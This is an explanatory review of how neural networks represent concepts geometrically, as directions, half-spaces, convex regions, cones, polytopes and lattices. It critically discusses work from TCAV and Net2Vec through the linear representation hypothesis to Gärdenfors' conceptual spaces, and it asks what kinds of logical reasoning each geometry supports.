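# Directions, regions and cones: how neural networks represent concepts, and what reasoning each geometry supports

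## Concepts as shapes in a network's activation space

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for one input form that input's activation vector. The vector space containing these vectors is the layer's activation space, which many papers call "latent space". A layer with 512 units has a 512-dimensional activation space, and every photograph given to the network becomes one point in it.

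A concept here means a property or category that people can name, such as "dog", "striped" or "not red". To study how a network represents a concept, researchers look for the points in activation space that belong to it. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a concept as a yes-or-no label on a dataset, and its geometry as the set of activation vectors that the network produces for the examples labelled yes. That set may be flat-sided, round, wedge-shaped, curved or in several pieces. Its shape limits what anyone can infer from it about how one concept relates to another.

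### Finding a concept from examples

The usual procedure for finding a concept's direction comes from two methods published in 2017 and 2018. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A user picks photographs that illustrate a concept, such as striped textures, adds random photographs, runs both sets through the trained network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then separates the two groups of activations with a hyperplane, a flat boundary that in two dimensions is a straight line. The concept activation vector is at right angles to this boundary and points to the striped side.

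If a small step along the vector raises the network's score for "zebra", that prediction is sensitive to stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this happens. Because the procedure returns a vector for any set of images, even a random one, Kim and colleagues repeated the fit, typically 500 times against fresh random images, and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from 0.5.

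*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) found that most concepts in a convolutional image network are spread over several filters, the network's pattern detectors. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs in the image. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi learned one weight per filter so that the weighted sum of the maps would mark the pixels showing the concept. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the weighted sum did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts. When the task was only to detect whether the concept appeared in the image, the figure was 88.1%.

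The lists of weights can also be added and subtracted, with crude results. Adding "blue" to "grass" and subtracting "green" gave a vector whose nearest concept was "sky", but the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Fong and Vedaldi named their method's linearity as its limit.

### What one vector leaves out

A concept vector for "striped" points toward "more striped" in activation space. It doesn't show how widely the striped examples are spread, how much they overlap with examples of another concept, or whether they form sub-groups.

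In some arrangements, no single vector can represent a concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a network that sorts pictures into tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network's last step, the readout, is a linear map followed by softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The boundary between any two classes in the last activation space is therefore a hyperplane, so an accurate network has to place the four animals where flat boundaries can separate them. Training doesn't require a flat boundary between striped and unstriped animals, because the labels don't include stripes.

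Suppose, in two dimensions, that tigers sit near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows. The point (0, 0) is halfway between tigers and zebras and also halfway between lions and cows, so it would have to lie on both sides of the line.

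Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the flat boundary with a kernel classifier, which can draw curved boundaries around separate clusters. In networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, it recognised concepts in unseen examples substantially more accurately than the linear classifier. They also compared the share of each class that fell inside a concept's region with the share that human annotators had marked with that concept. The correlations were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86, against 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV scores. This comparison somewhat favours the regions, because a TCAV score measures how a prediction responds to a concept, not how often the concept occurs.

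In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) measured the scatter more directly by fitting a separate concept vector to each image. Across six vision networks, many concepts split into sub-groups, as cars might split into nearby and distant ones, and related concepts such as "bus" and "truck" overlapped. More than 20% of a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to a different class. Some of this scatter comes from differences in background, because each vector separates an object from the background of its own image.

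In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, Tang and colleagues found that real pictures labelled "stripes" formed two angular clusters at layer 12. A flat boundary could still separate both clusters from other pictures, but a single average direction describes them badly. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) proposes a related hypothesis, that a vision model may represent a concept strongly for one kind of picture, yet that representation transfers poorly to other kinds.

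### Half-spaces, convex sets and cones

A linear classifier represents a concept as a half-space, the set of all points whose inner product with a fixed vector w is at least a threshold t. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. If w = (1, 2) and t = 4, the point (2, 1) is in the half-space because 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, while (1, 1) is outside because its inner product with w is 3. The half-space extends without limit in the direction of w, so a classifier for "striped" would still accept an activation a thousand times more striped than any real picture would produce.

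A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The square with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2) is convex. Removing the part where both coordinates exceed 1 leaves an L-shape that is not convex, because it contains (2, 1) and (1, 2) but not their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5). Half-spaces, balls and boxes are all convex.

A cone contains every positive multiple of each of its points, so membership depends on an activation's direction, not its length. In the plane, the first and third quadrants, including the axes, together form a cone. This cone contains the tigers and zebras of the example above but not the lions and cows. A convex cone also contains the sum of any two of its points. This cone is not convex, because it contains (2, 1) and (−1, −2) but not their sum, (1, −1).

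The conic hull of a set of vectors is the set of all sums of those vectors with weights of zero or more. For (1, 0) and (1, 1), the hull is the wedge where the second coordinate is at least 0 and at most the first. The point (3, 1) is in the wedge because it equals 2(1, 0) + (1, 1). The point (1, 2) is outside because it would need a weight of −1 on (1, 0). A half-space with threshold zero is a convex cone, but the half-space with threshold 4 is not, because halving (2, 1) gives a point whose inner product with w is only 2.

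Fitting such shapes to examples does not show which one a network uses. Tang and colleagues fitted several to the same activations and tested them on new examples. Cones covered 97.5% of a concept's new instances, and balls covered 97.0%. But in tests with equal numbers of instances and non-instances, only about 58% of the examples inside the cones and 57% of those inside the balls were instances. A shape covering the whole space would score 50%. The fitting procedure stretches each shape until it covers every example in the fitting set, so a few outliers can make the shape very large.

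### From shapes to a logic of concepts

If each concept is a set of points, logical operations on concepts correspond to set operations. "Striped and red" is the intersection of two regions, "striped or red" is their union, and "not striped" is everything outside the "striped" region. "Every dog is an animal" holds if the region for "dog" lies inside the region for "animal", a relation logicians call subsumption. A logic of concepts is a language of such expressions and rules for which statements follow from which.

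The intersection of two convex sets is always convex, but their union often is not. For example, the smallest convex set containing the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 runs from 0 to 3, so it includes 1.5, which is in neither interval. The complement of a convex set may not be convex either, as with the outside of a disc. If every concept must be convex, "or" and "not" therefore need substitutes for union and complement, and some familiar laws of logic may fail for those substitutes. *Orthologics for Cones* (Leemhuis, Özçep and Wolter, 2020) develops such a logic for closed convex cones, in which the negation of a cone is its polar cone, the set of vectors at an angle of at least 90 degrees to every vector in it.

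Other geometries of this kind come from knowledge representation, the branch of AI that expresses knowledge in formal languages. The survey *Geometric Relational Embeddings* (2023) covers systems that learn a ball, box or cone for each concept in an ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and their relations. If one concept subsumes another, its shape contains the other's. *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?* (2018) uses the term "geometric model" for an arrangement of regions that captures an ontology's rules. In all these systems the designers chose the family of shapes before training, whereas nobody chooses one for an ordinary vision network, which learns from labels or captions.

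### The open question

Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, 2024) reviewed the methods descended from TCAV and Net2Vec and asked whether trained vision models use any of the geometries designed for reasoning. They argued that reasoning with concept regions works only if the regions' shapes are constrained, so the geometry of concepts and the reasoning it permits depend closely on each other. Research had so far uncovered little of that dependence, they wrote. They recommended looking for the known geometries inside trained models, and thought cones promising because versions of "and", "or" and "not" are defined for them.

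In knowledge representation, the ontological commitment of a representation is the catalogue of concepts and relations it allows. Concepts apply to one thing at a time ("this is a dog"), and relations connect two or more ("the head is part of the person"). The choice of catalogue makes some inferences easy and others hard. Lee and colleagues point out that grouping "dog" and "cat" under "pet" makes it easier to predict that they will appear alongside people than placing them in a zoological tree does.

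Concept vectors support only a few kinds of reasoning. Cosine similarity approximates "is similar to", and vector addition gives a rough "and". Comparing the vectors can still reveal associations that nobody intended, such as a link between "apron" and "female". A class hierarchy recovered from the last layer of ResNet10, a small vision network, grouped things by how similar their usual backgrounds look, whereas the lexical database WordNet groups them by zoology. To check subsumption (whether one concept falls under another) or negation, a researcher needs a concept representation in which those relations are well defined.

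Whether concepts are directions or regions remains an open question. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, proposed that concepts in the vision model DINO are convex regions rather than directions. For language models, *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still begins with the question of what a concept is, and describes recent work that challenges the direction-based view and favours clusters or regions.

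### "Optimised for" and "supports reasoning"

The claim that "networks are optimised for this geometry" is ambiguous. It can mean that the architecture forces the geometry, whatever the weights. With a softmax readout, for example, the boundary between two classes is flat even before training. It can also mean that training favours the geometry, because the data and the objective push activations towards one of the many arrangements the architecture allows. When Tang and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch, training reshaped concept regions differently at different depths. The widest angular distance between a concept's examples and their central direction (measured as 1 minus the cosine) shrank from about 0.61 to 0.28 in the final block, but grew in the earlier blocks they tracked.

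At its weakest, the claim that a network represents a concept with a particular geometry means that a probe, a small classifier trained on the finished network's activations, can use that geometry to detect the concept. This is easy to achieve in high dimensions. In a space of 399 or more dimensions, a hyperplane can split 400 points in general position no matter how they are labeled, so only accuracy on new examples counts as evidence.

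A probe can be accurate on new examples without revealing the shape of a concept's representation. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It distinguishes what a probe can recover from the path that activations trace when one quantity changes and everything else stays fixed. A linear probe uses only a few directions, so the path can bend in the others without affecting the probe's accuracy. In one such model, MolmoBot, linear probes could recover the distance to a target object from the activations. But the model encoded short and long distances along two nearly perpendicular directions, with fine resolution for grasping and coarse resolution for the approach.

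"Supports reasoning" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a person studying the network can draw inferences from the geometry. For example, someone who has the regions for "dog" and "animal" can check whether one contains the other, which is informative even if no later layer uses the containment. The stronger meaning is that the network itself computes with the geometry. To show this, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, moving MolmoBot's activations along the axis between "gripper open" and "gripper closed" reversed the command to the gripper.

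*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) studies two shapes that earlier work had found a language model using: a circular pattern for arithmetic on months and a helix for predicting line breaks. The model's activations were noisier than these ideal curves. Training them to match the curves more closely corrected some of the model's errors, although the training never supervised its answers. Replacing the activations with the ideal shape, without training, helped less, so part of the gain probably came from changes elsewhere in the network. Both tasks involve counting along an ordered scale, which is very different from negation or subsumption.

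## Directions and half-spaces

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Early support came from word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same vector as the step from "man" to "woman". How often this kind of vector arithmetic solves analogies depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that one set of embeddings, GloVe, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and under 30% in a larger one.

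Some concepts clearly aren't represented by a single direction. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weaker claim that some concepts have directions is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues argue that a testable claim must specify a single model, layer, concept and dataset, and how much error is allowed.

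### Adding and thresholding

A direction d that represents a concept supports two operations on an activation h. Steering adds a positive multiple of d to h, which should make the concept more present in the network's output. A linear probe tests whether the concept is present by comparing the inner product d·h with a threshold.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connected the two operations for the last layer of a language model. There, the probability that token y (a word or part of a word) follows text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the activation for the text and γ(y) is a vector of learned weights for the token. Adding αd to λ(x) therefore changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by α times d·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If d represents the change from male to female, this inner product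 must be positive. The corresponding product must be zero for pairs that differ in an independent respect, such as "king" and its French translation "roi", so that steering towards "female" doesn't change the language.

The steering vector d and the difference γ(queen) − γ(king) belong to different spaces, and the formula does not make them equal. Park, Choe and Veitch showed that they match under an inner product that puts independent concepts at right angles. They approximate this inner product by whitening the token vectors, which means subtracting the average vector and then rescaling the space so that the vectors spread equally in every direction. The same vector then works for both detecting and steering.

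This result covers only the last layer and concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. It is unclear how the result would apply to "truthfulness". In the experiments that Lee, Canby and colleagues reviewed, probing and steering mostly worked best in the middle layers, and researchers don't yet know why.

### What directions leave out

A symmetric measure such as cosine similarity cannot express subsumption. Every dog is an animal, but most animals are not dogs. The cosine similarity of "dog" and "animal" is the same in either order, so it does not capture this difference.

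Adding thresholds to directions lets one concept contain another, but only if the two share a direction. Suppose "dog" is the half-space w·x ≥ t and "animal" is the half-space v·x ≥ s. If v and w point in different directions, some step lowers v·x without lowering w·x, and repeating that step leads out of "animal" without leaving "dog". To be contained in "animal", "cat" would need the same direction too, and then either every cat would be a dog or every dog would be a cat. Containment could still hold among the activations that occur in practice, because these fill only part of the space.

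A half-space also cannot express the exclusive-or of two attributes ("one or the other but not both") in the plane of those attributes. If each attribute is scored 0 or 1, the points to accept, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are opposite corners of a square, and the points to reject, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are the other two corners. No straight line can separate the two pairs, just as none could separate the tigers and zebras from the lions and cows earlier.

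To separate points with exactly one of two attributes from the rest using a half-space, a network needs a third coordinate. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 when their attributes are present and 0 otherwise, and x₃ is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, the half-space x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ ≥ 1 contains exactly those points.

A network trained on move lists from the board game Othello may be a real example. Lee, Canby and colleagues report that linear probes for black and white discs were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99% at the fourth layer. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Colour is therefore the negated exclusive-or of "mine" and "black to move", which a half-space in the plane of those two features cannot express.

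### Categories as polytopes

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". It represented each concept as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. A category such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} becomes a polytope, the smallest convex set containing the vectors for its four members.

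Park and colleagues also derived a rule for hierarchies, in which the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". This is because moving from animals in general to mammals should not change how strongly the output is about an animal. For example, if animal = (2, 0, 0) and mammal = (2, 1, 0), the difference is (0, 1, 0). It is perpendicular to the animal vector but not to the mammal vector, so this relation, unlike cosine similarity, distinguishes the general concept from the specific one. The researchers estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3, and reported that the vectors fitted the theory.

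In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the same code on concepts that should not produce the same geometry. "Joy" was roughly perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each of about 100 unrelated things, formed polytopes just as the animal categories had. Even random token vectors from an untrained model produced both perpendicular directions and polytopes.

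Whitening accounts for part of this. If a space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Take six such vectors of length 1, a to f, and declare that a, b and c are "bleggs". Let the blegg vector be their average, p = (a + b + c)/3. Then p·a = 1/3 and p·p = 1/3, so p is perpendicular to a − p, exactly as the rule for hierarchies requires, although the category means nothing. (Golechha and colleagues used the sum of a, b and c, for which this relation fails, but the average repairs their example.)

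Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make every pair perpendicular. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a cosine typically around 1/√n in n dimensions, or about 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of the Gemma model. Random vectors form polytopes just as easily, because a random vector almost never falls inside the polytope formed by a few others.

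Park and colleagues compared true parent concepts with random vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues consider this contrast nearly trivial. For a child vector m and a random vector r, m·r is close to zero, so r·(m − r) is close to −r·r, which is far from zero whatever concept m represents. A stricter comparison keeps the nesting of categories but scrambles their members, as the nonsense categories did.

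None of this rules out hierarchical structure in language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces it to how often words appear near one another. In word2vec embeddings, the first principal components (the directions of greatest remaining spread) separate the broad branches of WordNet, and later ones separate the finer branches. The same pattern appears in large language models, and it doesn't require concept vectors to be exactly perpendicular.

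### Concepts as intersections of half-spaces

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) still represents attributes such as "can fly" as directions, but it represents a concept as the region where several attributes hold at once.

The underlying logic is formal concept analysis, which starts from a table of objects and their attributes. A formal concept pairs a set of objects with all the attributes they share, and the set must include every object that has all of those attributes. Suppose doves fly, wolves hunt and eagles do both. Then {dove, eagle} with {flies} is one formal concept, and {eagle} with {flies, hunts} is another.

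The meet of two concepts is the most general concept below both. The meet of "flies" and "hunts" contains only the eagle and has both attributes. The join of two concepts is the most specific concept above both, and it has only the attributes they share. "Flies" and "hunts" share none, so their join contains all three animals. A lattice is an ordering in which every two concepts have a meet and a join.

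Xiong fills in the table from activations. Each attribute m has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m. An object with vector v has the attribute to the degree σ(α(v·d_m − τ_m)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and α controls how sharp the boundary is. Treating every degree above a chosen level as "yes" produces a yes-or-no table, and Xiong proves that its formal concepts form a lattice. The proof holds for any yes-or-no table, including a random one, so evidence about language models has to come from how well the table matches the facts.

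Geometrically, each concept is an intersection of half-spaces, one per attribute. This removes the difficulty with dogs and cats, because both can have all the attributes of "animal" plus different ones of their own. Both regions then lie inside the region for "animal", and neither has to contain the other.

If one point lies on the boundary of every attribute, moving the origin to that point turns these regions into convex cones. Suppose "flies" is x₁ ≥ 2 and "hunts" is x₂ ≥ 3. Their intersection is a quadrant with its corner at (2, 3), and subtracting (2, 3) from every vector moves the corner to the origin. In general, the shift is a vector c with Dc = τ, where the rows of D are the attribute directions and τ is the vector of thresholds. Adding a third attribute, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4, would leave no such c, because the first two attributes require c = (2, 3) and 2 + 3 is not 4.

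A solution always exists when the attribute directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This condition is easy to meet because Xiong's datasets have 60 to 184 attributes, while the models' activation spaces have thousands of dimensions. Being able to write the regions as cones therefore reveals little about the network.

### Testing attributes and subsumption

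Xiong tested the idea on three language models, using objects from five domains of WordNet: 7,342 animals, 7,704 plants, 2,506 foods, 1,009 events and 2,802 cognition concepts. GPT-4o proposed attributes for each domain, such as "lays eggs", and labelled every object. Each object's vector was its last-layer activation, averaged over tokens and synonyms.

Xiong used linear discriminant analysis to find an attribute's direction. This method takes the difference between the average vectors of objects with and without the attribute, and corrects it for the spread within each group. The threshold was halfway between the two groups' average projections.

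For subsumption, Xiong gave each concept a profile π, which lists its average projection on every attribute direction, scaled so that the whole profile has length 1. The inclusion score for "every A is a B" is

Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)), with φ(x) = log(1 + e^x),

where both sums run over the attributes m. This is an average of how strongly A shows each attribute, with more weight on the attributes that are strong in B. Suppose the only attributes are "flies" and "hunts", and the profiles are (0.71, 0.71) for "eagle" and (1, 0) for "bird". "Every eagle is a bird" then scores 0.67, and "every bird is an eagle" scores 0.62.

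With 100 attributes, however, a typical profile entry is only about 0.1 in size, and σ(0.1) is 0.525, so every score lies within about 0.03 of 0.5. Which of two concepts is rated more specific depends almost entirely on which profile has the higher average, and much less on whether the attributes match. Turning these scores into yes-or-no answers requires a carefully chosen cut-off, which Xiong doesn't give.

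The table below shows F1 scores in percent. F1 combines the share of "yes" predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found. Each cell lists the scores for Xiong's method, a baseline that uses only average vectors, and a random baseline, in that order.

| Task and model | Animals | Plants | Food | Events | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, LLaMA 3.1 8B | 82.5 / 63.7 / 45.3 | 82.4 / 63.3 / 47.3 | 80.1 / 68.1 / 46.4 | 71.5 / 63.9 / 48.6 | 75.0 / 68.4 / 50.1 |
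| Attributes, Gemma 7B | 83.2 / 50.1 / 45.3 | 83.2 / 51.3 / 47.3 | 80.0 / 51.2 / 46.3 | 71.4 / 52.2 / 47.8 | 75.4 / 56.3 / 50.1 |
| Attributes, Mistral 7B | 81.8 / 62.0 / 45.0 | 81.7 / 61.4 / 47.5 | 78.2 / 62.1 / 45.5 | 69.7 / 56.5 / 49.0 | 74.1 / 63.3 / 49.3 |
| Subsumption, LLaMA 3.1 8B | 77.1 / 66.7 / 47.3 | 70.4 / 63.8 / 47.6 | 75.4 / 55.7 / 33.3 | 68.3 / 59.1 / 50.2 | 69.6 / 56.8 / 49.8 |
| Subsumption, Gemma 7B | 75.1 / 63.4 / 50.6 | 71.4 / 60.9 / 49.5 | 75.6 / 50.6 / 39.1 | 65.6 / 55.6 / 49.9 | 66.4 / 53.4 / 49.5 |
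| Subsumption, Mistral 7B | 72.1 / 64.9 / 49.3 | 57.1 / 60.5 / 48.2 | 62.0 / 54.8 / 33.3 | 61.8 / 55.0 / 49.2 | 61.1 / 52.6 / 48.8 |

Xiong's method beat both baselines everywhere except on subsumption among plants in Mistral 7B. Xiong mentions a training set but describes no split between training and test objects, so it is unclear whether the scores come from held-out objects. With 1,009 event vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA 3.1 8B, a high score on the objects used for fitting would mean little. However, overfitting alone would favour events, the smallest dataset, and events have the lowest attribute scores.

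GPT-4o's label table already contains much of the hierarchy, because related animals share attributes. Neither baseline measures how well the labels alone would predict the hierarchy.

In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger tested the inclusion score on another model, Phi-2, and obtained accuracies of only 42–56%, where guessing gives about 50%. Xiong's attribute data were not public, so they used principal components instead of attribute directions. The inclusion score treats a positive projection as a sign that an attribute is present, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Their result therefore suggests that the score depends heavily on well-chosen attributes, and does not refute Xiong's result.

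### A mismatch in the meet and join formulas

Xiong defines the meet of two concepts as having all the attributes of both. But the formula for scoring a meet takes the smaller of the two profile values for each attribute, and the formula for a join takes the larger. If "flyer" has the profile (1, 0) and "hunter" has (0, 1), the meet formula gives (0, 0), a concept with neither attribute. The join formula gives (1, 1), which fits the definition of the meet.

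The formulas for the meet and join appear to be swapped for attribute profiles. A minimum would be correct for the meet if the numbers measured how much an object belongs to each concept, because an object in the meet must belong to both. Xiong also approximates the join geometrically by the conic hull of the attribute directions, which has a similar problem. For the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), that hull is the first quadrant, which is the meet.

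Xiong sampled 200 pairs of concepts per domain and ranked candidate words for each pair's meet and join. The method ranked the correct WordNet answers higher than either baseline did. The published examples of joins are sensible, such as "canine" and "predator" for dog and wolf, so the code may differ from the printed formula. The meets are less convincing. Those for horse and zebra include "pony" and "stallion", neither of which is a zebra, and those for sparrow and robin include "songbird", which is more general than either.

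### When generalisation requires directions

The work so far looks for directions in trained networks. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked when a network must have these directions. Compositional generalisation is the ability to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations, such as a person sitting on a cat.

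The theorem concerns k concepts with two values each, such as colour (red or blue) and shape (circle or square). The encoder, which turns images into vectors, stays fixed. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains a linear readout for each concept on some of the 2^k combinations of values. The training set can be either any 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations or one combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single concept.

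Uselis and colleagues impose three requirements:

- Divisibility: the readout has a region of activation space for every combination.
- Transferability: after training on any allowed set, the readout classifies all combinations correctly.
- Stability: readouts from different allowed sets give the same probabilities for every image.

If all three hold, each image's vector is a sum of k parts, one per concept, and the step from red to blue is perpendicular to the step from circle to square. The argument uses the known result that when a hyperplane can separate the classes, gradient descent drives the readout towards the boundary with the widest margin. Stability then forces every training point to lie at the edge of that margin, so changing the shape cannot affect the colour score. Changing one concept therefore adds a fixed vector that points along the readout's weights for that concept and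 is perpendicular to the steps for other concepts.

A small example shows why the right angles matter. If the red circle is at (0, 0), the blue circle at (1, 0), the red square at (0, 1) and the blue square at (1, 1), training on any three of them gives the same colour boundary, x₁ = 0.5. If both squares are then moved 0.5 to the right, the colour and shape steps still add to give the blue square, but they are no longer perpendicular. Training without the blue square now puts the boundary at 2x₁ − x₂ = 1, with the red square on the red side. Training without the red square puts it at x₁ = 0.5, which passes through the red square.

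Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for the same two-valued setting. They show that k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has.

The theorem assumes that every combination of values can occur, as with colour and shape. It doesn't apply to subsumption, because nothing can be a dog without being an animal. Exact additivity also places the four combinations of two concepts at the corners of a parallelogram. Because the diagonals of a parallelogram cross at their midpoints, no linear readout of the whole space can detect "red or square, but not both". The extra coordinate that solved the exclusive-or earlier would make this possible, but it would break the additivity.

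Uselis and colleagues then measured trained models: CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They used image sets that systematically vary properties such as shape, size and position. They estimated each value's part of the vector by averaging the vectors of all images with that value. Sums of these parts explained 40–60% of the variation in the relevant directions, against 12–42% for a random baseline. Probes trained on 10% of the combinations classified unseen combinations more accurately in models whose vectors were more additive.

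In the trained models, steps for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Their steps were thus closer to perpendicular, although independent random directions in 1,000 dimensions would be closer still, at around 0.03. The trained models only partly satisfy the theorem's conclusion, and the link with accuracy is a correlation. Exact stability is also an idealisation, and Uselis and colleagues leave open what geometry follows when readouts agree only approximately.

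## Convex regions

Xiong's concepts are intersections of half-spaces, so they are convex. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors made the more general claim that the concepts people find natural are convex regions, and researchers have since tested it on neural networks.

### Conceptual spaces

In Gärdenfors' theory, every object is a point in a space of qualities, and objects that seem similar lie close together. The space consists of domains such as colour, taste and shape. The dimensions within a domain are integral, meaning that an object with a value on one must have a value on the others. For example, a colour with a hue must also have a brightness. A property such as "red" is a convex region of one domain. A concept such as "apple" combines properties from several domains, with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the properties vary together.

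The theory is about natural concepts. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) cites a definition of these as concepts that many languages have a word for and that people learn without much instruction. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández-Conde objects that Gärdenfors in practice applies the theory to nearly every concept, excluding only artificial ones such as "green before a certain date and blue after it".

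Hernández-Conde mainly objects that Gärdenfors' arguments don't support a requirement as strong as convexity. Star-shapedness is a weaker requirement. A region is star-shaped if it has a central point from which a straight line to any other point in the region stays inside it. A plus sign meets this requirement, but it isn't convex because a line between the tips of two neighbouring arms leaves the shape.

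### From prototypes to convex cells

People treat some members of a category as more typical than others. Robins are more typical birds than eagles, and eagles are more typical than chickens. Gärdenfors explains this with prototypes. If the mind stores one central point, the prototype, for each category and assigns each new object to the category with the nearest prototype, the space splits into Voronoi cells. Each cell contains the points closer to its own prototype than to any other.

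With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, these cells are convex. A point x is at least as close to prototype p as to prototype q when |x − p|² ≤ |x − q|². The |x|² terms cancel, which leaves 2x·(q − p) ≤ |q|² − |p|², a half-space. For example, if p = (0, 0) and q = (4, 0), the condition is x₁ ≤ 2. The cell of p is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each other prototype. Gärdenfors also argues the converse, that a convex region has a centre, so its members can be more or less typical.

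Hernández-Conde answers that star-shaped regions also have a centre, and that sorting by nearest prototype guarantees only star-shaped cells. Suppose p is the nearest prototype to an object o, and a lies on the segment from o to p. Then every point within distance |a − p| of a is also within distance |o − p| of o, by the triangle inequality. No other prototype is that close to o, so none is closer to a than p is, and a belongs to p's cell. This proof works for many measures of distance, but the proof of convexity requires Euclidean distance.

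Under city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension, the region of points closest to a prototype may not be convex. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (6, 3), the point (4, 0) belongs to the first, because its distances to the two prototypes are 4 and 5. The point (0, 6) also belongs to the first, with distances of 6 and 9. But their midpoint, (2, 3), has distances of 5 and 4, so it belongs to the second.

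Whether the cells are convex therefore depends on how people judge similarity. Gärdenfors relies on experiments in which Euclidean distance matched people's judgements about integral dimensions better than city-block distance did. Hernández-Conde points out that this is circular, because Gärdenfors also classifies dimensions as integral when Euclidean distance fits people's judgements best.

The fit isn't exact either. Both distances belong to the family (Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|^r)^(1/r), with r = 1 for city-block and r = 2 for Euclidean. Hernández-Conde cites a 1972 experiment in which r = 1.7 fit best. That value produces non-convex cells, but the boundaries straighten as r approaches 2, so the result is compatible with approximate convexity.

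Even Euclidean distance doesn't guarantee convex cells if distances are weighted differently for different categories. Hernández-Conde imagines someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but few foxes, and is therefore less likely to call an animal a fox. One possible model he gives multiplies the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples of that category the person has seen.

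Suppose the dog prototype is at (0, 0) with a weight of almost exactly 1, and the fox prototype, based on a single example, is at (3, 0) with a weight of 2. "Fox" is then the disc of radius 2 around (4, 0), and "dog" is everything outside it. The dog region is neither convex nor star-shaped around its prototype, because the line from (0, 0) to a dog at (7, 0) passes through the fox region. Hernández-Conde leaves it to experiment whether people weight categories like this. If they do, his weaker requirement fails along with Gärdenfors' stronger one.

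### Learning, perception and communication

Gärdenfors also argues that convex concepts are efficient, because a person has to remember only the prototypes, compares each new object with those alone, and can learn a concept from a few examples. Hernández-Conde accepts these advantages but attributes them to the prototypes, not to convexity, since city-block cells are just as efficient to store and use and need not be convex.

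Convexity has one advantage for learning that star-shapedness lacks. If "cat" is convex, someone who has seen two cats can infer that everything between them is a cat. If "cat" is only star-shaped, this inference is safe only when one of the two is the central point, and a learner with few examples may not know where the centre is. This would make convex concepts useful, but it isn't evidence that people have them.

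The direct evidence for convexity comes from perception. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, describe convexity as a remarkably regular property of categories of colour, taste and vowel sounds, though they concede that it may seem a strong assumption. Hernández-Conde replies that other domains may work differently, and notes that Gärdenfors has acknowledged that the colour findings don't automatically extend to them.

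Balkenius and Gärdenfors also consider convexity crucial for effective communication. To support this claim, Gärdenfors has cited work by Gerhard Jäger in which convex categories result from the cultural evolution of language. But Jäger's model assumes Euclidean distance, which forces the categories to be convex, so Hernández-Conde concludes that the model can't confirm the claim.

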